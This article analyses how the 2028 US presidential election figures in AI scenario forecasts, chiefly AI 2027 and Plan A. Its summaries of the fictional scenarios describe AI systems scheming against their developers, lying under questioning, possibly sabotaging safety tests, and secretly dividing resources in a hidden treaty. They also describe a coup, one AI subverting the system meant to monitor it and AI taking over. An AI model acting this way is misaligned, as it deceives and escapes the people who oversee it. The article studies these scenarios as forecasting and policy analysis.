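# The 2028 United States presidential election in AGI scenario forecasts

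## What scenario forecasts are, and how a vote could matter in them

The United States elects its next president on 7 November 2028. The Constitution bars Donald Trump from being elected a third time, so both parties must find a new candidate, and the winner takes office in January 2029. Several detailed accounts of how artificial intelligence might develop cover this period. They are based on the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could arrive within a few years. Superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, could follow soon after. On that timeline, the campaign and the largest decisions about AI would fall within months of each other.

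A scenario forecast is a dated narrative of one possible future, meant to be plausible in detail rather than to make a single prediction. The best known is *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, until the story splits into two endings, Race and Slowdown. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published it on 3 April 2025 as their best guess at what was coming. The group's next big scenario, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026 and is usually known by its subtitle, Plan A. It describes what its six authors want governments to do. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists them as Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo.

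Other writers have published related kinds of scenarios. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes five futures for policymakers, including one in which AI progress plateaus. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the British Government Office for Science, also describes five, for departments that want to test their plans. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists three earlier stories as the standard for rivals to meet: Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, L Rudolf L's *A History of The Future* and Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan*.

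### How the authors write them

Kokotajlo and colleagues began at the present day and wrote the period up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and wrote the following period, continuing until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They write that they had no particular ending in mind, and the one they reached was Race. They later added Slowdown because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The 2028 presidential campaign appears in the Slowdown branch.

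For 2025 and 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* mostly extrapolates trends in computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores. These trends are little help in predicting what a president or a chief executive would do, so the team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame. As AI Futures Project describes the game, eight to fourteen people play for four hours, starting from April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose that date because they regard it as the last moment in their story that comes close to a robust prediction. The election is nineteen months later. The web edition of *AI 2027* also warns that its forecast is much less well grounded after 2026, and that AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

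The method is also biased toward making the choice of president seem unimportant. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 post, the AI Futures Project recommends asking whether each scenario's world is "in equilibrium", meaning that each actor has already made the moves that best serve its interests. Wargames help here because every player pursues the aims of an assigned role. But if presidents in a scenario do whatever the role demands, it hardly matters who holds the office. One reader commented that the equilibrium test breaks down with a leader like Trump, who in the reader's view often acts on ego or whim. If that is right, who wins matters more than a wargame would suggest.

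### One path, without odds

A probability forecast states how likely an event is to happen by a given date, and anyone can score it for accuracy afterwards. A scenario writer has to choose one course of events. AI Futures Project concedes that a sentence such as "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" does not fit into a story, so readers cannot tell which parts the authors would bet on and which they included because the plot needed them. For example, a candidate's lead in the polls appears as well supported as a forecast of computing power.

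The more turning points a story has, the less likely all of them are to happen. If a story has ten, each with an 80% chance given everything before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). Readers tend to feel that a longer story is more likely, because events that are easy to picture seem more likely. Psychologists call this effect the simulation heuristic.

Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the prose of AI 2027, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the year in the title was Kokotajlo's mode, the most likely year for AI to start rapidly improving itself. Kokotajlo's median, the point with equal chances on either side, had already slipped to 2028, and others on the team had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly "80th percentile fast". A one-year delay can move superintelligence from before the 2028 election to after it.

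The case for trusting scenario forecasts rests largely on Kokotajlo's record. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which by Alexander's account anticipated the following years remarkably well. Alexander is a colleague of Kokotajlo's and not a neutral judge, but he does list misses. Kokotajlo expected American chip restrictions on China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not happened by the spring of 2025. Because that second miss concerned AI's effect on politics, there is some reason to trust the campaign chapters less than the technical ones.

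Plan A needs to be read differently because it is a recommendation. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it is deliberately a bit optimistic about the choices governments make. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise by "narrative fiat", while its rivals still have to behave believably. An election in such a text therefore shows what the plan requires from American politics, but is poor evidence of what American voters would do. A reader commenting on the launch of AI Futures Project's scenario complained that the plan assumes political leaders will see AI as the safety community does by 2028, and asked for a list of such assumptions.

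The British scenarios are even less like predictions. For the original 2023 set, the Government Office for Science took five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and had experts vote for the five most useful. It declines to estimate how likely any of them is.

### What an election can do

Political scientists have long disagreed about what a vote accomplishes. One view is that voters try to select a competent person with decent aims and leave the decisions to that person. Another is that voters sanction officials who have done badly by removing them from office, and the threat of removal gives later officials a reason to do better. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 2012) contrasts these views. It defines officials as accountable to voters when there is an understanding that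 the officials must act on the voters' behalf, and when some rule lets voters reward or punish them for how they do it.

Selecting the better candidate can conflict with sanctioning the incumbent. A voter who looks only to the future has no reason to punish a failed incumbent if the challenger seems worse, and an incumbent who knows this has less to fear. The sanction is even weaker in 2028 because the sitting president is not on the ballot, so voters can punish only his party or his chosen successor.

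A third view treats the vote as a mandate, an instruction to carry out what the winner promised. The 2024 election is an example from AI policy. The law firm Mintz's *A Preview of AI Priorities Under the Next Presidential Administration* (2024) called it the first presidential election in which both candidates had been vocal about AI, but cautioned that campaign statements often do not carry over into government. Trump had pledged to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and he revoked it on his first day back in office. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) judged that his AI policy since then was basically what he had promised.

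That episode fits the definition of a *channel of influence*, a vote where a different result would have led to a different decision about AI. The opposite is *ratification*, a vote that approves decisions already made that would have stood whoever won. The size of the margin and how much the candidates talked about AI do not determine which kind of vote it was.

Voters can also have influence before anyone votes, when officials change course for fear of losing. This is called an *anticipated reaction*. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described in the 1930s how people in power often adjust to people who have given them no order, because they foresee the response. Kartik and Van Weelden (2018), in *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, model something close to this. Voters in their model cannot observe what an officeholder really wants, so the officeholder acts to build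 a reputation and improve the odds of re-election, which may help or harm the public. Anticipated reactions are hard to document, since few officials admit to them, but they mean that the prospect of an election may considerably change what officials do in the preceding year, even if the result changes nothing.

### Four conditions

For a vote to be a channel of influence over a particular decision, four things must hold.

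1. The decision is still open on election day.
2. The candidates differ on it, enough that they would decide differently.
3. Voters can judge it, which means at least knowing that the question exists and roughly where each candidate stands.
4. The winner has the authority to carry the choice out.

The Supreme Court vacancy of 2016 illustrates how a presidential vote can matter. Justice Antonin Scalia died that February, and the Republican majority in the Senate refused to consider President Obama's nominee, so the seat was still vacant on election day. The vacancy was front-page news for months. Donald Trump had published lists of judges he would choose from, and Hillary Clinton would not have chosen anyone on them. Presidents nominate justices but the Senate confirms them, so filling the seat depended on both. Trump won, his party held the Senate, and Neil Gorsuch took the seat in April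 2017. Had Clinton won, the seat would have gone to someone else, or stayed empty if the Senate had kept refusing.

Four years later, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September, and the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett on 26 October 2020, eight days before election day. The candidates differed as sharply as in 2016, and voters knew it, but the seat was already filled, and the appointment stood after Trump lost. The case also shows that fear of losing can work against voters, because an officeholder who expects defeat may hurry to settle a matter while he still can instead of changing course to please them.

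The condition that voters can judge the decision needs a qualification, because an election can change AI policy even if hardly anyone voted with AI in mind, as may well have been true in 2024. In that case the vote affects the outcome by accident, and voters cannot be said to have steered it. The AI Futures Project expects this problem to grow. In its *Summary* of AI 2027, it predicts that the public will probably not know what the best AI can do as superintelligence approaches, which leaves little oversight of the few executives and officials who make the pivotal decisions. Selecting a candidate partly gets around this, because voters can form a view of the person who would negotiate a treaty before there is a draft to assess.

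The essay *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that general-election candidates will all adopt cautious language about AI by default, so the real choice comes earlier, in the primaries. If so, the primary vote could matter even if the two nominees end up sounding identical, and comparing only the nominees would miss its effect.

### When a scenario leaves the election out

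Some scenarios that cover 2028 never mention the election. This is often weak evidence that their writers think it would not matter, because a short narrative has to skip most of what happens in a year, and some omissions are part of the method. For example, the Government Office for Science leaves all British policy intervention out of its five futures so that departments can test policies against them, not because it expects the government to do nothing until 2030.

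In the Race ending of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues mention no election in the chapter on 2028. Just before that chapter, they write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. The missing election is at least consistent with that claim. If a scenario makes no such claim, a missing election is weak evidence, and readers have to rely on what the story specifies about who controls the AI and from what date.

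## The 2028 election in AI 2027

AI 2027 follows the 2028 presidential campaign from the March primaries to the November vote, but only in its Slowdown ending. Everything it dates to 2027 and later is fictional. The sitting Vice President runs as the candidate of the party in power. AI 2027 does not name him or his opponent, or identify either one's party. The two endings share the same story up to October 2027, and by then much of the public has turned against AI.

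### Before the campaign

In the AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain spends 2027 building AI that does AI research, and it keeps its best models to itself. In January, about 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know what its newest model, Agent-2, can do. In February, the company briefs the government, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone mentions nationalizing OpenBrain, but tech industry leaders advise against it. The President follows their advice and settles for extra security requirements in the company's defense contract.

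In AI 2027, OpenBrain wants good relations with the executive branch because hardly anyone else could still stop it. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to do so. If that is right, the choice of president should matter a great deal.

In AI 2027, most Americans dislike what they can see of AI development. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. In July 2027, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper model to the public, 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. Its net approval then falls from −35% toward −40%. The White House knows how unpopular AI is. It offers job training and unemployment insurance and points to the booming stock market, but it continues the race with China and leaves its AI policy unchanged. It responds this way again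 more than once before the election.

In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its latest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times in October, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress subpoenas officials and executives. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, declare that stopping AI is their top priority, and governments from Europe to China call for a pause. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine 20% of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem, which puts it at the top of Gallup's list for the first time. Gallup lets people name any problem, so AI can top the list even though most people name something else.

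The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials. The committee's authority comes from that contract, not from an act of Congress. Officials consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but back down after its employees protest intensely. This is one of the few times in the story that protest clearly changes a decision, and it is by employees rather than voters. The administration then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

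The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers want to stop because the whole project depends on a system that may be plotting against it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the fictional Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The reader then chooses between two endings. The ten-member committee votes 6–4 to carry on in Race and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in Slowdown, a difference of two members' votes.

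### The campaign in the Slowdown ending

According to the AI Futures Project, the members vote to slow down because of "immense public pressure" and their own fear that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. OpenBrain first locks the memory bank that half a million copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can read and check. Researchers then question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and persuade the company to shut Agent-4 down.

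The President and the chief executive announce that they take safety very seriously, but the public is still angry. Some people want to shut AI off entirely, while others want to race faster. Some call for the government to step in, and others blame it for the situation. Beyond general hostility to AI, public opinion would give the government little clear direction. Congress passes a few payments for workers who have lost their jobs, similar to the COVID payments.

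The slowdown sets OpenBrain back by only about three months. AI 2027 measures the pace of research with a *progress multiplier*, the number of times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. Agent-4 had a multiplier of about 70. Its replacement in November 2027, Safer-1, reaches only 20, but it reasons in plain English, so researchers can see when it is scheming. By January its successor, Safer-2, performs about as well as Agent-4 did in October, and it is both readable and aligned. In February Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200.

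In November 2027 the President protects OpenBrain's position by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. He shuts down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sells it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the merger depends on the cooperation of the companies' leaders, who bring no lawsuits and accept token payments in return for places in the new structure. Earlier in the story they warn that forcing a merger against the leaders' will would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", but suggest that the leaders could perhaps be bought off.

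China asks for a mutual slowdown in December. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and nothing happens. In February 2028 Safer-3 sets out three choices for the President: hold back and let China overtake, race until America can crush China, or make a deal. After consulting his advisers and the Oversight Committee, he chooses to race. AI 2027 calls this strategy "We win, they lose", a phrase from the investor Marc Andreessen. Job losses accelerate, and populists in both parties demand stricter controls on AI.

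When the Vice President enters the Super Tuesday primaries in March, AI is the public's top concern, and most people want it to stop. OpenBrain's net approval has recovered, but only to about −20%. Although the administration has spent the past year pushing AI forward, the Vice President campaigns on its record of preventing OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence, a claim that can only refer to the slowdown the committee voted for in October. He is trailing badly. The committee's members support different candidates, and they agree to give both major parties the same help from its AI.

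In April, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence called Safer-4. Some of its researchers beg for more time, because humans can no longer check the work and AIs wrote most of the safety tests, but the company goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. In May, the President tells the public, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI. The Vice President, who two months earlier was running on having prevented dangerous superintelligence, celebrates the achievement in the speech accepting his party's nomination. He could say that this one is safe, but voters have no way to check. AI 2027 also places the convention unusually early, since both parties held theirs in July or August in 2016, 2020 and 2024.

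### The treaty and the vote

The arms buildup continues through June. At a summit that month, the American delegation claims that China's new model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and offers tests to prove it. The Chinese leadership has older models run them. DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it has sabotaged the tests, and the talks stall.

In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4, admits that it does not care about China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. The two AIs divide the resources of space, and Safer-4 gets the larger share because its side is stronger. They also write a second treaty for the public, which AI 2027 calls a decoy. Under it, both countries will replace their AI chips with new ones that can only run a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty. The mechanism that enforces the public treaty also secretly enforces the private one. Safer-4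 reports all of this accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its own government only about the decoy.

Americans and Chinese alike welcome the agreement, and the Vice President's poll numbers rise sharply. The US government knows the real terms, but American voters can hardly know them, because anything published in Washington would also reach Beijing. DeepCent-2 has agreed to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government if it chooses, and around 2030 the AIs on both sides arrange a bloodless coup in China.

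By September the Vice President leads by five points. In March voters were angry that the government seemed to be hiding things, anxious about their jobs and frightened of the military buildup. Since then the administration has released more information, the buildup has slowed and the treaty has brought peace. Voters are mostly judging how the past few months have gone, which fits the sanctioning view of elections, except that the Vice President gets the credit for what the President achieved.

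In October, Safer-4 is managing the loss of jobs so well that people are happy for machines to replace them. In November, the Vice President "wins the election easily" and announces a new era. AI 2027 gives no vote share or turnout and does not mention the congressional elections on the same day.

### The main decisions

The table lists the main decisions in the Slowdown ending. The last column is partly inference, because AI 2027 never discusses what a different result would have changed.

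| Decision (all fictional) | Date | Who decided | Could voters still change it in November 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and restrict Agent-4 | October 2027 | Oversight Committee, 6–4 | No. OpenBrain shut Agent-4 down and has since built four successors |
| Merge rival American AI projects into OpenBrain | November 2027 | The President, with the companies' leaders | In principle, but the companies have shared staff and computing power for a year |
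| Pursue "We win, they lose" | February 2028 | The President, after consulting advisers and the committee | There is little left to change, because the treaty has replaced it |
| Build Safer-4 | April 2028 | OpenBrain | No. It already exists and advises the government |
| Make the treaty with China | July 2028 | The two AIs negotiated it and both governments agreed | Partly. The countries are still replacing their chips, but backing out would be costly |

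The treaty is the decision closest to still being open at the time of the election. Chip replacement begins in August and should take several months, and by October the new chips are a significant minority of the total. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the two countries can replace their most important chips first, which makes cheating or leaving damaging early on. The countries are really committed once a large majority of chips run Consensus-1, because a government that then wanted to attack the other country would first have to defeat much of its own computing infrastructure. This might happen around January 2029, when a new president would take office. AI 2027 never suggests that the opposition candidate wants to abandon the treaty, but if the candidate did, November might have been the last good opportunity to vote for that.

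AI 2027 also describes no Senate vote on the agreement. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but presidents often avoid this step by making executive agreements, which a successor can usually drop more easily. In the story, the chips would keep the agreement in force whether it was a treaty or an executive agreement.

### The Race ending

When the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027, and the delighted committee soon gives it more autonomy.

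In AI 2027, DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government, and he has heard a case for misalignment that scares him. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. The American public mostly supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and he nods. AI 2027 mentions no public reaction after that, and no official who worries about the next election.

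In December 2027, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5, and most of them talk to it for hours every day. Politics becomes friendlier and less partisan. According to AI 2027, humans' last plausible chance of control probably ends with that month, eleven months before the election.

In the Race ending, Agent-5 gains power by lobbying, trading favors and giving better advice than anyone else, so it does not need to rig a vote. Electoral politics appears briefly, when AI 2027 lists what to do about the opposition party and the voters among the things that distract officials from asking whether they should trust Agent-5.

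The 2028 chapter runs to the end of the year without an election. This omission means little by itself, because AI 2027 also skips the 2026 midterms, when humans are still firmly in charge. The rest of the 2028 chapter is better evidence that an election would change little. By the middle of the year, Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power, officials almost always accept its recommendations, and it has completely subverted the system meant to monitor it. The armed forces are starting to take humans out of military decisions. An election would replace some of the officials who take Agent-5's advice, but Agent-5 would advise their successors too. By 2029 leaders lead in appearance only, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

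Voters in the Race ending would probably not have tried to vote the government out anyway. AI 2027 describes the 2028 economy in nearly the same words in both endings: AI handles the job losses so well that people are happy for it to replace them, growth is enormous, and politicians are unusually generous to people who have lost out. In Slowdown, this passage comes one month before the Vice President easily wins the election, while in Race, the AI behind the prosperity is planning a takeover. Voters who judge a government by its results would see much the same results in both endings and could easily re-elect the incumbent party in either.

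### Reading the election as ratification

In the simplest reading of the Slowdown ending, voters approve decisions that others have already made. All five decisions in the table come before the vote, and four come before the Vice President accepts his nomination. The last, the treaty, comes about four months before election day.

In its chapters after the election, AI 2027 describes robots, fusion power, a basic income, a surveillance system and the settlement of the solar system. It never mentions anything the new President does, so its account of 2029 and 2030 could stay the same if the other candidate had won.

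Nothing that AI 2027 describes depends on who won the election. This does not quite prove that the decisions would have stood whoever won, because AI 2027 never describes what would have happened if the Vice President had lost. The candidates disagree about one important matter, whether Congress should control the AI, and a different result could have had effects that the scenario leaves out.

### Reading the election as influence

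The case that the election influences the outcome rests mainly on what happens before the vote. AI 2027 gives public pressure as one of the two reasons for the October slowdown. It also lists public support for a deal among the reasons both governments accept the July treaty. If the October pressure changed even two votes on the committee, it prevented human extinction in the scenario.

The timing of the treaty is also consistent with the administration acting on how it expected voters to react. The Vice President was trailing badly in March. Over the next six months, the administration released information, slowed the buildup and made peace, which addressed two of the three complaints that had hurt him. The President could also ask a superhuman AI which policies people wanted, although the opposition could do the same.

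The Race ending is a good test of this reading, because the public mood is the same in both endings until the committee votes. In both, the same newspaper publishes the leak, 20% of the public name AI as the top problem, and Congress issues subpoenas. In the Race ending, the committee then votes 6–4 to continue. The members' own fears do not explain the difference either, because they hear the same warning from the same researchers in both endings. Public pressure may have made the slowdown more likely, but it did not guarantee it.

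Public pressure may have affected the committee's decision, since pressure matters most when a vote is close, and this one was 6–4. Without the leak, OpenBrain might have kept using Agent-4 without a serious debate, so the whistleblower, the newspaper and the angry public may deserve credit for giving the safety researchers a chance to win. It is unclear how much the election contributed. The election was thirteen months away, about half of the committee members were company executives, whom voters cannot remove, and AI 2027 does not say that any of the officials was thinking about 2028.

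The treaty gives weaker support to the influence reading. In Race, most of the public wants talks in November 2027 and China offers major concessions, but the President refuses. In Slowdown, China wants a mutual slowdown in December, but neither government acts. In February 2028 the President chooses to race despite public unrest. By March most people want AI to stop, and in April OpenBrain builds a superintelligence. The public opposes the race throughout, but policy doesn't change until July.

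Opinion therefore does not explain the timing. The most obvious alternative explanation is the AI. In July, both AIs support an agreement and make a convincing case that each country can verify the other's compliance. In the Race ending, Agent-5 instead promises a decisive victory over China. America is ahead in both cases, so its lead does not explain why the President accepts a deal in one and refuses it in the other.

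The approaching election might partly explain why the President refuses talks a year before the vote but accepts a treaty four months before it, when his party's candidate is in trouble. But the two situations differ in so many other ways that the election's effect cannot be isolated. AI 2027 also gives the same reasons for the American and Chinese governments' agreement, although China's leaders face no competitive national election. Public opinion can evidently matter in the scenario even where people cannot vote their government out.

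When officials respond to the public, they usually offer economic aid. The White House offers job training in August 2027, Congress sends payments that autumn, and both parties promise a basic income in May 2028. These measures look like ordinary electoral politics and probably improve many people's lives, but they don't change what OpenBrain builds. On balance, AI 2027 supports a limited version of the influence reading, in which an angry public can sometimes tip a close decision if it finds out in time. The November vote itself ratifies decisions already made.

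### How much weight the story can bear

The AI Futures Project says it does not recommend either ending. The authors do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, although they think slowing down in October is better than racing. Kokotajlo and Lifland also say they hope what they depict does not happen. The Vice President's victory therefore does not imply that the authors approve of him or of how he wins.

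The slowdown ending of AI 2027 was written second, as an attempt to find the most likely way humans could stay in control after the October crisis. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that this was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. That outcome required the committee to vote the other way, and public pressure helps make the vote believable. The public's success in this ending is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had simply asked what would happen next.

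AI 2027 has no explanatory notes in its chapters on the September polls and the November vote. Its most direct comment on the election is in an appendix, where it calls the election "mostly fair". According to another appendix, humanity gets through the Slowdown ending thanks to luck, rude awakenings, changes of course, intense technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Some of the rude awakenings involve the public, but the list does not include voters or elections. A future election does have a role in one note, where members of Congress might delay a power grab until the public can vote.

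*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Any particular disruption is unlikely, so a writer who always picks the most likely next event will leave out nearly all disruptions, and the story will move too fast. This is clear in the campaign chapters, where the Vice President wins his nomination, no scandal or court ruling interrupts the race, and the polls move once, in the direction the treaty would suggest. In July of the real 2024 campaign, a gunman wounded one candidate and the other withdrew.

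The same commentary puts the median date for humans losing control at around 2030 or 2031, compared with the end of 2027 in the single most likely story. The president elected in November 2028 serves until January 2033. If MIRI's median is about right, the decision about whether to slow down would come during that president's term, and voters would be choosing one of the people who make it.

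## The 2028 election in Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, a year before AI companies would otherwise have automated all of AI research. The winner of the November 2028 election therefore takes office with the largest decision about AI still open, whereas in AI 2027 the main decisions were made months before election day. Voters still play a limited part in bringing about the deal, although on timing alone they should matter more in Plan A than in any other scenario. They make AI a subject that no candidate can avoid, but the deal results from a series of alarming events and a president who is prepared to act on them.

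Everything the story dates to 2027 and later is fictional.

### Congress acts first

The story opens in 2027, when AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves, are already common in the workforce. AI cannot yet improve itself without human researchers, but the concentration of power it brings has become a political crisis. Congress passes the AI Transparency Act of 2027, which requires companies to report their models' specifications and limits the gap between the AI they use internally and the AI they release.

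The limit on that gap addresses a problem from AI 2027, where OpenBrain kept its best models to itself. Under the act, voters in 2028 would at least know roughly what AI models exist.

The act nevertheless changes little, according to *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, SmarterX's summary of the scenario. This is probably because a duty to report does not slow research and an American law does not restrict laboratories in China. SmarterX also describes power concentrating in the president and a few chief executives, which makes the election more important but does not give voters more say over the companies.

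The 2029 deal goes much further and makes all AI research public. Kokotajlo already expects companies to resist a milder demand, that they let the public use the advanced models they now keep for internal testing. *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report by tportal that draws on the Washington Post, gives his remark as roughly "We predict that companies won't like it." A weak first law is therefore believable, since Congress would be legislating against the wishes of a rich industry and before the worst alarms. The motive in the story is worry about power, which legislators could share even if no one had campaigned on it.

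### A campaign about AI

AI is the biggest topic of the 2028 race, according to SmarterX's summary. In the scenario, people keep asking both candidates what they will do about AI, and both try out "increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail", according to a line quoted by a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post.

That line shows high *salience*, meaning that voters give the issue a lot of weight when they choose. Candidates can infer from high salience that voters want something done, but not what they want done. Both candidates are improvising and moving toward more drastic action, so a voter frightened of AI could find something to like in either and would have trouble using the vote to choose between policies. Of the ways a vote can matter, this most closely matches an anticipated reaction, because the candidates adjust to the voters before anyone votes.

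The same reader saw a danger in this for Plan A. If AI is the most salient issue, the reader argued, the candidates will try to outdo each other, and the one with the simplest solution, a government takeover of the AI companies, will win. The reader cited the Defense Production Act and past nationalizations as legal precedents, and Prohibition as proof that American politics is capable of drastic moves. The reader found it odd that the scenario leaves this option out, given how unpopular the companies are.

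The objection is a good one because voters can matter without wanting this particular plan. Plan A depends on private companies. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that under the deal, existing American and Chinese firms keep training AI in data centers that both governments monitor. If a president won on a promise to nationalize the companies, the inspections might survive, since the president could still let Chinese inspectors into government data centers. But nationalization would seriously threaten the plan's other aim, which is to spread AI among dozens of companies so that no small group controls it.

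### From the vote to the deal

In Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten, several "Mythos moments", named after Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos, persuade the government that AI is spiraling out of control. Officials want to slow down, but analysts keep warning that if America does so alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. A "hypothetical wise statesman president" resolves this by proposing a deal for the two countries to regulate AI together.

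Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a review of the plan, gives a similar account, in which further Mythos moments and anxiety about jobs build demand for action, and the two governments then rush into a stopgap deal. Of the causes listed, only job anxiety works through ordinary voters. It could push a president toward an agreement whether or not the campaign had mentioned one.

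In Alexander's account, Chinese leaders accept the agreement because they share the American worries about speed, social disruption and extinction, and because they are losing the race and an enforced tie would improve their position. These reasons don't depend on American voters, but the diplomacy works only as long as America is ahead.

The two governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centers that each side can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. For the system to work in 2030, engineers have to start in 2028 or 2029, so the outgoing president might have to handle some of the preparation. If nothing were ready when the winner took office, the new president might be able to offer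 only a stopgap.

The election falls in the middle of this sequence, but little seems to follow from its result. Alexander explains how the deal comes about without mentioning the 2028 election. A long review on the forum LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*, does the same, and expects frightening events, or "fire alarms", to push governments into something like the plan. The winner matters in these accounts because a president has to make the offer, but the winner's promises and margin of victory play no part in the explanation.

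Kokotajlo's own remarks are similar. tportal quotes him as expecting the US president to panic about AI at some point, though he doesn't say which president, and hoping that ideas like Plan A will be part of public debate by then. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he puts the president's decision in 2028 or 2029. If it came in 2028, Trump would still be in office, and voters would be choosing his successor during or after the crisis.

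### If the other candidate had won

If the other candidate won, the same frightening events, job losses and Chinese interest in a tie would remain. The new president would also have proposed dramatic ideas about AI during the campaign. Either winner would therefore probably take major action on AI.

It is much less clear that either winner would offer a rival parity while America is ahead, open American research to the world and let foreign inspectors into American data centers. In September 2026, President Trump considered part of that trade and turned it down. After a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that he put the American lead at a year or more and said he was not looking to open the technology up. The two governments did agree on a channel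 for AI-related incidents and on talks in November. Days earlier, Campbell (2026) had judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible.

Trump's refusal shows that an American lead, which makes China willing in Plan A, can make a president unwilling. But Trump was not facing the crisis that Plan A imagines, so his refusal doesn't show what a frightened president would do. A president's temperament and beliefs would matter a lot, especially because in the story the President and Xi settle some of the limits on AI by telephone, with less of the usual procedure to restrain them.

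The winner's party might matter too. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that only a right-wing president could make such a deal, just as only Nixon could have opened relations with China. Nixon's long anticommunist record protected him from charges of weakness. If the reader is right, Plan A needs a particular kind of winner, so the 2028 vote could affect its chances after all. But Trump has that kind of record and has refused to make such a deal, so being on the right is at best one of the requirements.

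Plan A's low odds limit how much the election result could affect it. Its authors give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening, according to Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's blog. If two candidates are equally likely to win, the overall chance of Plan A is the average of its chances under each. At 15% overall, the largest possible gap is 30 points, with a 30% chance under one candidate and zero under the other. At 3%, the largest gap is 6 points. The real gap would almost certainly be smaller, because Plan A is not likely to have exactly zero chance under either candidate and because a later president might make the deal instead. Even a five-point difference would matter a great deal to anyone who shares the authors' view of the danger, but Plan A would still be more likely to fail than succeed whoever wins.

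### Keeping the deal through later elections

Plan A requires the agreement to last from 2029 until about 2040, so it has to survive at least the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Voters in those elections may have more power over the deal than voters had over its creation, because a president can abandon an agreement far more easily than negotiate one.

Alexander treats the AI deal's collapse as the biggest risk of going too slowly, and in Astral Codex Ten he cites two precedents. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one was suspended in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, because Trump campaigned against it in 2016, won, and withdrew in 2018. Clinton would presumably have kept it. A candidate in 2032 could campaign against the AI deal in the same way.

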